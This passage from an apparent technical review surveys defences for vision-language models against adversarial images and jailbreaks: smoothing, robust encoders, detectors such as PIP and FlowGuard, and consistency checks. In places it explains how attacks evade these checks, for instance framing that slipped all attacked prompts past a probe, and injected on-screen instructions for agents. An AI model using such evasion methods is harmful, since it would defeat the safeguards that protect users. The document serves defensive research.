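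Suppose the attack fails on any one copy with probability $\alpha$, independently of the other copies. The number of failures $K$ among $N$ copies then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $N$ tosses of a biased coin. The vote defeats the attack with probability

$$P(K\ge N/2),\qquad K\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(N,\alpha).$$

With ten copies, an $\alpha$ of 0.8 gives 99.4%, but an $\alpha$ of 0.4 gives only 37%, which is worse than using a single copy. Voting amplifies the majority result, so it helps only if the noise breaks the attack more than half the time.

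SmoothVLM's guarantee combines this formula with the assumption that blanking enough of the patch nearly always breaks the attack. Sun and colleagues support the assumption with measurements. They also tried optimising patches to survive random blanking, but the optimisation had not succeeded after about 50 minutes on one GPU. The adaptive attack therefore takes a lot of compute, though a determined attacker could run it for longer. They acknowledge that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to perturbations spread over the whole image.

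The published algorithm also has a practical problem, because its judge compares each answer with the attacker's target text, which a real defender doesn't know. A deployed version would need a more general test, such as whether the answers agree with one another.

### Randomised smoothing for classifiers

SmoothVLM's vote is adapted from randomised smoothing, a method for image classifiers that comes with a full proof. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, set out the standard version. Given a classifier $f$, the smoothed classifier returns the label that $f$ gives most often under noise:

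$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ P\big(f(x+z)=c\big),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Here $z$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. If the winning label takes a share $p$ of the votes, and $p$ is above one half, then no change to the image with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the winner. $R$ is the certified radius, the size of pixel change within which a property of the output is proved to hold. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, it is about 0.64.

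The proof works because changing the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is short compared with the width of the cloud, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much. The proof covers every attack within the radius, including future ones.

The guarantee can require heavy noise and a lot of computation. A $\sigma$ of 0.5 is half the full brightness range, enough to make many photos hard to recognise. Estimating $p$ tightly has usually taken 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the model per image.

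### The difficulty with free text

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a vision-language model writes sentences. If every possible sentence were its own class, "a dog with a frisbee" and "a dog carrying a frisbee" would count as votes for different classes. A majority would be rare, and without one the formula gives no radius.

Seferis and colleagues have a second language model sort the answers into groups, either by meaning or simply as harmful and harmless. The vote is then over groups. The judge will make some mistakes, so they correct for them. If it errs at a rate $e$ in both directions, and a group's observed share is $q$, the true share is

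$$p=\frac{q-e}{1-2e}.$$

With $q=0.9$ and $e=0.05$, the true share is 0.944. Random errors pull an observed majority towards one half, so a defender can safely ignore them.

That conclusion depends on the errors being symmetrical. Suppose only 45% of the answers are harmless, and a judge recognises all of those but also passes 20% of the harmful ones. It will count 56% as harmless, so the system will certify a model that usually gives harmful answers.

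In tests on LLaVA 1.6 with $\sigma=0.5$, using 100 copies took 2.8 seconds on four high-end GPUs and gave about half the average radius obtained with 10,000. For one of the harmful requests, the model mostly complied under noise, so there was no safe majority to certify. The tests covered only whether answers were harmful. A caption that calls a dog a fire hydrant is harmless in that sense, so such a certificate would not rule it out.

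### A bound on the embedding

Feature-Space Smoothing avoids the problem of comparing sentences by certifying the embedding, before there is any text. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, whose work first circulated in January 2026, scale each embedding $f(x)$ to length 1 and replace it with its average under noise:

$$\hat f(x)=\mathbb E_{z}\big[f(x+z)\big].$$

They then measure how well the encoder tolerates noise on a given image. Their robustness score is

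$$S(x)=\tfrac12\Big(1+\mathbb E_{z}\big[\cos\big(f(x+z),f(x)\big)\big]\Big).$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A score of 0.95 means that noisy copies have an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to the clean image.

The theorem concerns any attacked image $x'$ whose distance from $x$ is at most $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. If $\Phi^{-1}(S(x))>\epsilon/\sigma$, then

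$$\cos\big(\hat f(x'),f(x)\big)\ \ge\ 2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S(x))-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)-1 .$$

The proof rescales similarity to the clean image to run from 0 to 1 and treats it like a vote share. By the same overlap argument as before, moving the image a distance $\epsilon$ can lower $\Phi^{-1}$ of that share by at most $\epsilon/\sigma$. Converting back to a similarity then gives the bound. The average of many unit vectors has a length of at most 1, so rescaling it to length 1 can only raise a positive similarity. The condition ensures that the similarity is positive by keeping the bound above zero.

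Suppose the score is 0.95 and the noise is 0.5. $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)$ is about 1.645. An attack of length 0.25 subtracts 0.5 from this, leaving 1.145, which guarantees a similarity of at least about 0.75. An attack of length 0.5 subtracts 1, and the guaranteed minimum falls to about 0.48. Beyond a length of about 0.82, the condition fails and the theorem gives no guarantee.

### The denoiser and the feature mapper

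Ordinary encoders score poorly because their training didn't include such heavy noise. Xia and colleagues add two small networks and leave the encoder and language model unchanged.

The denoiser cleans each noisy copy before it reaches the encoder. It is trained to restore the original pixels and to produce an embedding close to that of the original image. After the encoder, the feature mapper corrects the embedding further. It is trained to move noisy embeddings towards the clean one while preserving their usual average and spread, so that they remain suitable input for the language model. The theorem applies to any encoder, including one with these parts attached.

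Xia and colleagues define the certified radius as the largest change for which the theorem guarantees a similarity of at least 0.5. The figures below are for noise of 0.5, with 10,000 noisy copies per image.

| Encoder | Average radius, averaging alone | Average radius, with both networks | Images certified at length 0.5, with both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 37.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 56.4% |
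| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 22.0% |

The two networks more than quadruple CLIP's radius. But their training images and the test images came from the same 50 ImageNet categories. The radii could be smaller for web pages and scanned forms, which look quite different.

### How small the certified radius is

Most attacks in this field have an $\ell_\infty$ budget, so the radius needs converting. A change of 8/255 in every value of a 224 by 224 colour image has an $\ell_2$ length of

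$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 12.2,$$

which is about 27 times CLIP's certified radius of 0.455. At 16/255, the budget of the perturbed photo, the ratio is about 53. Even one brightness step in every value has a length of 1.5. To stay within the radius, an attacker could alter only about 9% of the values by one step each. The theorem is correct, but it covers changes far smaller than those used in practical attacks.

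In tests, the smoothed encoders resisted larger perturbations than the proof covers. Xia and colleagues gave the attacker access to the denoiser, mapper and encoder, and counted an image as protected if its similarity to the clean embedding stayed above 0.5. Under the stronger of two attacks, CLIP stayed protected in 98.0% of cases for perturbations of length 2, 58.2% at length 4 and 5.4% at length 8. The weaker attack left 79.8% protected at length 8, so using it alone would have greatly overstated the protection.

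### Encoders trained to resist attacks

Retraining the encoder is an older route to stable embeddings. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, trained FARE by minimising

$$L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi(x')-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

For each training image, an attack searches for the allowed change that moves the new encoder's embedding $\phi(x')$ furthest from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. Training then shrinks that distance. Because the original embedding remains the target, developers can put the new encoder into an existing LLaVA model without retraining the rest. This took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

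With a budget of 4/255, attacks meant to make LLaVA produce an exact sentence succeeded in all 150 trials with the ordinary encoder and in none with the sturdier version of FARE. FARE was less effective against attacks that only tried to spoil the caption. On COCO, these lowered the caption score to 40.9 with FARE and to 3.1 with the ordinary encoder. FARE also lowered the score on clean photos from 115.5 to 102.4.

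Protection drops quickly when attacks exceed the perturbation budget used in training. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the classification accuracy of a version of FARE trained at 2/255 fell from 70.6% on clean images to 44.6% under attacks at 2/255 and 18.6% at 4/255.

Several teams have tried to improve the training. *Sim-CLIP* (2024) replaces distance with cosine similarity, on the grounds that distances in high-dimensional space can fail to separate related images from unrelated ones. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) improves on FARE's caption score by an average of only 1.8 points at 8/255.

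A bigger gain came from dropping the requirement to stay close to CLIP's embeddings. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) put large, adversarially trained encoders into LLaVA and then trained the rest of the model to work with them. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) compared a wider set of encoders in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. Their best encoder of CLIP's size was adversarially trained on web-scale image-text pairs. Under a strong attack at 8/255, its caption score averaged 41.6, compared with 13.0 for FARE and 11.2 for Sim-CLIP. On clean images, it scored 96.1, close to ordinary CLIP's 100.3 and ahead of FARE's 87.6.

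The order of training matters. When Malik and colleagues trained the rest of LLaVA against attacks but kept an ordinary CLIP encoder, the clean caption score fell to 54.8 and the model scored zero under the strong attack. The same training with a robust encoder raised the score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5.

*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, a survey by Fu (2026, not the Fu of DiffCAP), favours methods that need no retraining. One such method, COLA, correctly classified 77.2% of a set of pet photos attacked at 1/255, compared with 31.1% for FARE. But COLA corrects an image's embedding using the text of the candidate labels, and open-ended captioning has no such labels. The attack also ran for only ten steps, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues found that even 500 were far too few to measure resistance to forced sentences, and used 10,000.

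### Tests on complete models

Xia and colleagues also tested smoothing inside complete vision-language models, without certifying the answers. They used eight noisy copies, noise of 0.25 and perturbations of up to 16/255. The figures below are for LLaVA-1.5 under FOA-Attack, the strongest of their three attacks on the undefended model. Each cell gives accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Task | Undefended | FARE | Feature-Space Smoothing |
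|---|---|---|---|
| Captions for 100 photos | 1% / 94% | 19% / 51% | 65% / 6% |
| Classification of 500 photos | 3.8% / 81.0% | 24.8% / 39.8% | 87.2% / 0.2% |
| 100 science questions with pictures | 22% / 22% | 32% / 0% | 43% / 0% |

Smoothing left LLaVA's accuracy on clean images unchanged in all three tasks, at 92%, 92.4% and 54%. It lowered the caption score of OpenFlamingo, another open model, by three points. FARE was at a disadvantage here because its designers had trained it for perturbations of at most 4/255. Most of the benefit in classification came from averaging, which gave 70.4% accuracy under attack without the denoiser and mapper.

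Combining a retrained encoder with smoothing gave mixed results. At 16/255, smoothing the ordinary encoder worked better than smoothing FARE in all three tasks. At 32/255, however, FARE with smoothing classified 48.4% of attacked photos correctly, compared with 35.2% for smoothing alone and 10.4% for FARE alone.

Going from one copy to eight raised the time per caption only from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds. At that rate of increase, certifying an image with 10,000 copies would take about nine minutes, so an agent could not do it for every screenshot.

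The attackers had access to the encoder and both added networks, but their attacks were probably weaker than they could have been. FOA-Attack could make changes of length 24 and still left an average similarity of about 0.59. The direct attack on CLIP pushed almost 95% of images below a similarity of 0.5 with changes of length 8, despite heavier smoothing noise. FOA-Attack has a different goal, since it moves an embedding towards a chosen picture rather than just away from the original, but the gap suggests that an attack designed around the smoothing would do better.

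Malik and colleagues' results on a simpler defence support the same conclusion. They added random noise to images at the time of use, which helped even when the attacker averaged over noise while preparing the attack, but they report that it does not protect against fully white-box adaptive attackers. Sturdy encoders have an advantage here because their robustness doesn't depend on the attacker failing to account for random noise.

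### What the feature certificate leaves open

A guaranteed similarity of 0.5 does little to ensure that meaning is preserved, because an embedding can keep most of its direction and still lose the detail needed to answer the question, such as a digit in a price. The theorem also does not cover the language model, which might turn a small difference in its input into a different sentence.

Xia and colleagues extended the proof to decisions based on cosine similarity, and their results show why text is hard to certify. With noise of 0.5, a smoothed CLIP classifier choosing among 50 categories was both correct and certified on 72.6% of images at length 0.5. With noise of 0.25, the figure for picking the right COCO caption was 19.6%, at a length of only 0.125. Many captions resemble one another, so a small shift in the embedding can change which caption is closest. A model writing freely has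 far more near-identical sentences to choose from.

The certificates in the table above also cover a single embedding of the whole image, whereas LLaVA's language model receives 576 vectors for different parts of the image. A bound on the whole-image embedding still allows large changes in a few of those vectors, which may be enough for an attack with a patch or a line of small print to succeed.

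Separate guarantees against changes to the image and to the user's text do not guarantee protection when both change at once. Suppose a safety filter flags a request when its smoothed score is above 0.5, and the score starts at 0.9. An image change alone might lower the score to 0.6, and so might a text change. The filter would still flag the request in either case, but the two changes together could lower the score below 0.5.

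Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a joint bound for this situation in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. The defender specifies how many words or tokens the attacker may change, and the theorem gives the image radius that remains safe. Their tests include memes whose picture and words are harmless separately but hateful together. The bound covers a filter's yes-or-no decision, so it doesn't certify free text.

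### The four test cases under smoothing

Smoothing is a strong defence against a fixed attack that perturbs the photo. At the test case's budget of 16/255, LLaVA's captions were right for 63% to 71% of attacked photos, depending on the attack, and matched the attacker's target for 3% to 6%. The certificate provides no guarantee at that budget. A robust encoder is a good starting point for a developer who can retrain the whole model, although the captioning evidence for such encoders only covers budgets up to 8/255.

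Voting has more support than averaging embeddings as a defence against the screen patch. SmoothVLM's tests used patches, whereas those of Feature-Space Smoothing used changes spread over the image. Switching a single colour value from off to on is a change of length 1, more than twice CLIP's certified radius. Votes are also easier to count for an agent than for a captioning model, because Seferis and colleagues' method applies directly when a model chooses from a fixed list of actions. It is unclear whether an agent can still read a screenshot with up to a fifth of its pixels blanked. A patch tuned to survive changes in rendering may also be less fragile than those in the SmoothVLM tests.

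Smoothing is a poor defence against instructions written in an image. Noise of 0.25, or about 64 brightness steps, might hide very faint text, but nobody in these studies tested this, and the same noise could obscure small print the user needs. Text that stays legible through the noise will still reach the language model. Jain and colleagues trace this kind of attack to the model's training to follow instructions, a weakness that a more stable encoder does not address.

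Smoothing does not stop the plausible pop-up. Every noisy copy shows the same "Continue" button, so the average embedding represents it accurately and a vote across the copies would still favour the click.

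## Checking whether an input looks unlike normal data

A distribution check tests whether the model responds internally to an image as it does to normal inputs, without altering the image. The defender runs a reference set of harmless inputs through the model and records some internal values, such as embeddings. The check then scores each new input by how far its values lie from the reference data. If the score exceeds a threshold, the check rejects the input or flags it for human review.

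The defender sets the threshold by choosing a false alarm rate. For a rate of 1%, they can score 1,000 harmless inputs and put the threshold near the tenth-highest score. The basic method needs no examples of attacks, so it might catch a new kind of attack.

### Distance from the average input

The classic score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding $z$ lies from the average and takes account of how embeddings normally vary:

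$$d(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean embedding of the reference set. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each number in the embedding varies and which numbers vary together.

Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. An image that is 2 above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.1 from the average. An image that is 2 above average on one and 2 below on the other has a Mahalanobis distance of about 8.9, because that combination almost never occurs. Both images are the same straight-line distance from the average.

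For an embedding of 1,024 numbers, $\Sigma$ has 524,800 distinct entries to estimate. With fewer than about a thousand reference images, the inverse doesn't exist, so defenders usually compress the embedding or simplify the matrix.

### Unusual inputs and malicious ones

A distance score measures how unusual an input is, but an unusual input may be harmless. Suppose a doctor uploads a scan of a rare bone disease to a model whose reference set consists of everyday photos. The scan will get a high score and trigger a false alarm.

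An attack can also produce an embedding that looks normal. The more closely an altered dog photo's embedding matches that of a real fire hydrant photo, the harder the attack is to detect with a score based on the embedding, because photos of fire hydrants are normal data.

Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, ran a test that shows both problems. They applied a general outlier detector, though not the Mahalanobis distance, to the last layer of LLaVA-1.5. It let through most of the successful attacks, cutting the success rate of one pixel attack only from 51.0% to 32.5%. It also blocked many unusual but harmless inputs, so the model's accuracy fell from 56.2% to 41.5% on VizWiz, a set of low-quality photos taken by blind people, and from 82.1% to 58.2% on MOSSBench, which contains harmless questions that sound sensitive.

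### A direction learned from attacks

Another approach gives up on catching every kind of oddity and looks for the particular change that attacks cause. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector*, call their version NEARSIDE. They took pairs of clean and attacked images and recorded the model's internal values, $E$, at the last token of the input. The average difference gives an "attacking direction":

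$$D=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(E_i^{\text{attacked}}-E_i^{\text{clean}}\big).$$

The score of a new input is the length of its $E$ along $D$, and the threshold is halfway between the average scores of the clean and attacked training images. Checking an input requires only one pass through the model, which took 0.14 seconds on LLaVA.

NEARSIDE's accuracy averaged 83.1% on LLaVA and 93.5% on MiniGPT-4, where guessing would give 50%. But it caught only 43.0% of attacks on one of LLaVA's three test sets. Huang and colleagues point out that a different threshold would have caught 87.6%, but they found it using the test scores, which a defender wouldn't have in advance. Judging from their figures, that threshold would also have increased the false alarm rate from about 1% to about 7%.

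NEARSIDE also needs examples of attacks. Its training images all came from one optimisation method aimed at producing harmful text, so the direction it learned may not work for attacks with a different goal.

### Signs that the model is inclined to refuse

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) looks for a sign that the model has partly detected a harmful request, even if it goes on to answer. The method uses a set of words typical of refusals, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unfortunately". At each layer of the language model, it converts the internal values at the last input token into scores for every word in the vocabulary. The cosine similarity between those scores and the refusal words measures how strongly that layer's values are associated with refusal.

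HiddenDetect sums this measure over the layers that best separate a few safe examples from a few unsafe ones, which in LLaVA-1.6 were layers 16 to 29. Jiang and colleagues also found that the measure peaks at a later layer when a harmful request comes with a picture, and that attacks succeed more often when it peaks late.

Papers on these detectors report results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5, but the value can fall far lower. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports 0.06 for a detector called GradSafe-Adapt on one attack, meaning the detector nearly always rated the attacked inputs as safer than the harmless ones.

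AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a detector can score well on it and still perform poorly at the low false alarm rates that defenders need. If the scores for normal and adversarial images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 catches only about 40% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, and one with an AUROC of 0.78 catches about 11%.

On LLaVA, HiddenDetect reached an AUROC of 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests with pictures, and 0.846 on FigStep, which puts the harmful request into the picture as text. On Qwen-VL, it reached 0.910 and 0.764. The harmless inputs in these tests were ordinary questions about pictures, so a difference in subject may explain part of these scores. In a text-only test with safe questions written to sound unsafe, HiddenDetect's AUROC on LLaVA was 0.868.

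### Asking whether there is a clock

*PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) detects attacks by asking the model a question unrelated to the user's request, "Is there a clock?", and recording its attention weights while ignoring the answer. These weights determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word.

InstructBLIP, the open model used most in PIP's experiments, turns a picture into 32 vectors and has 32 layers. PIP takes the strongest attention to each vector in each layer as the model produces its first word, which gives 1,024 numbers. A linear classifier, trained on 5,000 clean images and 5,000 attacked versions of them, then labels the image as clean or attacked.

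The classifier was trained on attacks with a perturbation size of 8/255. It detected 98.5% of attacks at 16/255 and 82.8% at 4/255, but only 38.2% at 2/255. PIP also detected at least 98% of images from an older attack on commercial chatbots.

False alarms are a bigger problem. The false alarm rate was usually about 1% on new images from COCO, the photo collection used in training, but about 10% on images from ImageNet, although both sets contain everyday photographs. At the 10% rate, half of all alarms would be false if one image in eleven were an attack, and real attacks are probably much rarer than that. Flagging an image only when three different irrelevant questions all raised the alarm cut the ImageNet rate to about 6%.

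Zhang and colleagues also report a 10% false alarm rate on COCO when the test attacks targeted the vision encoder, and they attribute this to the attack being unfamiliar. That explanation can't be right, because a false alarm is a clean image flagged as an attack. The clean images in that test may have differed, or the figure may be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to keep the attention pattern normal.

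### FlowGuard's comparison of image and text

FlowGuard, which Yeon and colleagues presented in July 2026, examines how the picture and the text combine. It runs the model three times: with the text alone, with the picture and a neutral prompt such as "Describe this image", and with both the picture and the user's text. Each run gives a probability for every possible first token of the answer. Call these distributions $P_t$, $P_v$ and $P_{tv}$. FlowGuard computes four numbers from them:

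$$U_v=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{tv}\,\|\,P_t),\qquad U_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{tv}\,\|\,P_v),$$

$$R=1-\mathrm{JSD}(P_t\,\|\,P_v),\qquad S=\tfrac12\big(H(P_t)+H(P_v)\big)-H(P_{tv}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is large when the first distribution gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the second. $U_v$ measures how far the picture shifts the answer from the text-only prediction, and $U_t$ does the same for the text. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD, is a symmetric version that ranges from 0 to 1, so $R$ measures how well the separate predictions agree. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $S$ is positive when combining the picture and text makes the model more certain.

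The idea comes from partial information decomposition, a theory of how two sources jointly provide information about a target. Computing that decomposition exactly would be impractical, so the four numbers are rough substitutes. FlowGuard records them for 10,000 harmless pairs of pictures and questions, then trains an algorithm called an isolation forest on them, without any examples of attacks. The algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random values and flags any input that ends up alone after few splits.

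The table gives attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5 for harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench. "Outlier detector" refers to the last-layer test described earlier. Llama Guard 4 is a separate safety classifier, and ECSO responds to a suspected attack by removing the image.

| Attack | Undefended | Outlier detector | Llama Guard 4 | ECSO | FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 38.2% | 24.5% | 6.2% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
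| Text: many examples of compliance (MSJ) | 58.4% | 41.6% | 8.5% | 57.1% | 14.2% |
| Text: words drawn in characters (ArtPrompt) | 52.0% | 36.8% | 5.8% | 49.2% | 9.1% |
| Text: repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 53.4% | 38.2% | 6.5% | 51.6% | 11.8% |
| Image: request as a picture of text (FigStep) | 84.0% | 39.4% | 4.1% | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Image: perturbation (VAJM) | 51.0% | 32.5% | 11.5% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
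| Image: perturbation (APGD) | 56.2% | 35.2% | 9.8% | 7.9% | 6.4% |
| Both: optimised image and text (UMK) | 96.0% | 52.8% | 11.5% | 12.4% | 8.7% |
| Both: keywords hidden in colours (CBSC) | 94.8% | 51.6% | 20.2% | 13.9% | 9.1% |
| Both: altered image, generic text (Jailbreak in Pieces) | 87.0% | 42.2% | 8.8% | 14.3% | 8.4% |

FlowGuard did best on the perturbations and on the attacks that use both image and text. Llama Guard 4 did better on text attacks and pictures of text. MirrorCheck and CIDER, which compare images with regenerated or cleaned versions, allowed 11% to 25% of the attacks involving images to succeed.

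FlowGuard handles unusual inputs far better than the outlier detector. With FlowGuard, LLaVA's accuracy fell only from 56.2% to 53.8% on VizWiz and from 82.1% to 79.5% on MOSSBench. The overall false alarm rate was 2.4%, and each check took 1.3 seconds. FlowGuard also works without the model's weights if the provider reveals the probabilities of the most likely tokens. When it was tested this way on GPT-4.1-mini, the average attack success rate was 10.4%.

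Those attackers did not try to evade FlowGuard. Yeon and colleagues also tested a white-box attacker who pushes the four numbers towards their normal values while seeking a harmful answer. They report that no setting achieved both a high success rate and a normal score. The attacker did make attacked inputs considerably harder to detect, as AUROC fell from its usual 0.94 to as low as 0.78 before the attack stopped working. In another test, the image and text both pushed the model to begin with "Sure, here is". That attack succeeded 86.4% of the time without a defence and 11.2% with FlowGuard. $S$ was −0.31 under attack, compared with +0.42 for harmless inputs, because the rest of the distribution was still disturbed even though the two sources agreed on the most likely token.

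### A probe that blocked no attacked prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, report a much worse outcome for a probe, a linear classifier applied to a model's internal values. They tested only text, so the result is indirect evidence about images. Applied to a middle layer of the language model Vicuna-7B, the probe separated harmful prompts from similar harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93. At the chosen threshold, it blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts.

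The attacker then wrapped each harmful request in fluent framing sentences and searched for combinations that would both pass the probe and get an answer. The probe blocked none of the resulting 300 prompts. They scored on average 66.4 points lower than the plain requests, and the highest score was −10.5, below the blocking threshold of −5.2.

Lowering the threshold was not a realistic remedy because the probe already raised too many false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set it to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in the benchmark. A second probe, which used an earlier layer, had mostly learned to tell topics apart. It separated two harmless collections from each other better (0.87) than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.64).

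On the more cautious model Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts. This count overstates the probe's benefit, because the same kind of attack had succeeded on the undefended model for only one of those 48 requests.

### Thresholds after a model update

A threshold can also fail without an attacker. When a provider updates its model, the new version may produce different internal values for the same input. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a November study of text models, kept each probe and its 1% threshold fixed while replacing the underlying model. It made 18 comparisons using 16 public updates.

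The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons. In the worst case, where a chat version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another comparison, between two chat versions of Mistral, false alarms fell by about 95%. A defender watching only for complaints about false alarms would have seen this as an improvement, but the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%.

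AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every comparison where the false alarm rate moved this much. If an update adds the same amount to every score, attacks still rank above harmless inputs, but many harmless inputs may exceed the old threshold. Eight of nine comparisons failed in the first group, where most updates replaced a base model with its chat version. Three of nine failed in the second group, where most updates were to models already trained to chat. The groups also differed in data and input format, so the type of update may not fully explain the difference.

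The defender can fix this simply by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold, which returned the false alarm rate to its target in the first group. But the stored prompts need protection, because with 1,000 of them and a 1% target, about ten scores determine the threshold. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

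### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Detectors for ordinary image classifiers have a poor record against attackers who know about them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors and concluded that properties thought to be inherent to adversarial images were not. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) later proved the result in its title, which gives a general reason for scepticism.

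Here, a detector is a classifier that can either label an image or reject it. It is robust at distance $\epsilon$ for a clean image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either rejects it or still gives the right label. Tramèr shows how to turn any robust detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at $\epsilon/2$.

Suppose the new classifier receives an altered image $\hat x$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. It runs the detector and, if the detector accepts $\hat x$, returns the label. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for any image $x'$ that the detector accepts, and returns the label of $x'$. At least one such image exists, because $x$ itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Whichever $x'$ the search finds,

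$$d(x,x')\ \le\ d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\ \le\ \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon ,$$

so the detector's label for $x'$ must be correct.

Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\epsilon$. The two problems are therefore equivalent apart from a factor of two in distance and differences in computation time.

This gives a way to judge claims about detectors. A detector that is 90% robust at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies a classifier that is 90% robust at 4/255, but the best classifier known at the time was only about 79% robust. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. The designers had probably tested these detectors against weak attacks, and later work broke many of them.

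The main gap in the argument is that it relies on searching for an accepted image, which takes too much computing time to be feasible for a neural network. A fast robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast robust classifier does. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness, and that the real limit seems to be a shortage of training data. The theorem also concerns the worst possible alteration, so a detector could still catch most fixed attacks. Finally, it assumes a clean original with a correct label, which fits a perturbed photo much better than a web page that was malicious from the start.

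### The checks applied to the four test cases

PIP has the most relevant evidence on the perturbed photo, since it caught 98.5% of fixed attacks at 16/255 on an open model. However, those attacks only tried to disturb the answer, and an attack that imitates a real photo of a fire hydrant may leave a more normal pattern. FlowGuard is a poor fit for captioning because, when the user asks for a description, the run with the neutral prompt and the run with the user's text are almost the same. An altered picture that consistently looks like a hydrant therefore creates little conflict to detect.

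None of these methods was tested on screenshots, so there is no good evidence on how well they detect the screen patch. Variation among photo collections was enough to raise PIP's false alarm rate tenfold, and web pages vary more than those collections. A defender would need reference data from the sites the agent visits. Even at FlowGuard's false alarm rate of 2.4%, about 38% of tasks with 20 screenshots would trigger at least one false alarm, if alarms occur independently.

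The results on FigStep are encouraging for the written instruction, but they cover a different kind of message. FigStep spells out a forbidden request, so HiddenDetect can find signs of refusal. An instruction to open a link or forward an email contains nothing the model has learned to refuse, and FlowGuard reports no results for such commands.

The plausible pop-up is built to look ordinary, so its internal representation should resemble those of harmless pop-ups. A distribution check would have difficulty detecting it for the same reason input screening would.

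## Checking that image, question and answer agree

Cross-modal consistency is agreement between the content of an image and a text, either the user's question or the model's draft answer. If the model captions a photo of a dog as a fire hydrant, a check that compares the photo with the caption can flag the mismatch.

Another kind of check gives the model several altered copies of one image with the same question. It compares the answers with each other but doesn't test whether any of them fits the image. If the model answers "a fire hydrant" for every copy, the image passes even if it clearly shows a dog. A harmless photo of a dog can also fail, for example if the model names a different breed each time.

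Four methods illustrate the two approaches:

| Method | What it compares | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | The image and a new picture generated from the model's answer | Detecting wrong descriptions |
| CIDER | The image and the question, before and after denoising | Detecting images that help harmful requests succeed |
| Multi-Shield | The image and a list of possible labels | Protecting image classifiers |
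| JailGuard | The answers to altered copies of the image | Detecting harmful requests and hijacked tasks |

### MirrorCheck redraws the caption

In *MirrorCheck*, Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024) tried the obvious test of measuring the similarity between image and caption directly. Using CLIP, they classified only 51% to 62% of images correctly, where guessing would score 50%. They cite evidence that models of this kind treat a sentence rather like a bag of words and handle positions and verbs poorly.

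MirrorCheck compares two images instead. The protected model first describes the input $x$ in a text $t$. A text-to-image model $G$ then draws a new picture from that text. An image encoder $I$ embeds both pictures, and MirrorCheck flags the input if

$$\cos\big(I(x),\,I(G(t))\big)<\tau .$$

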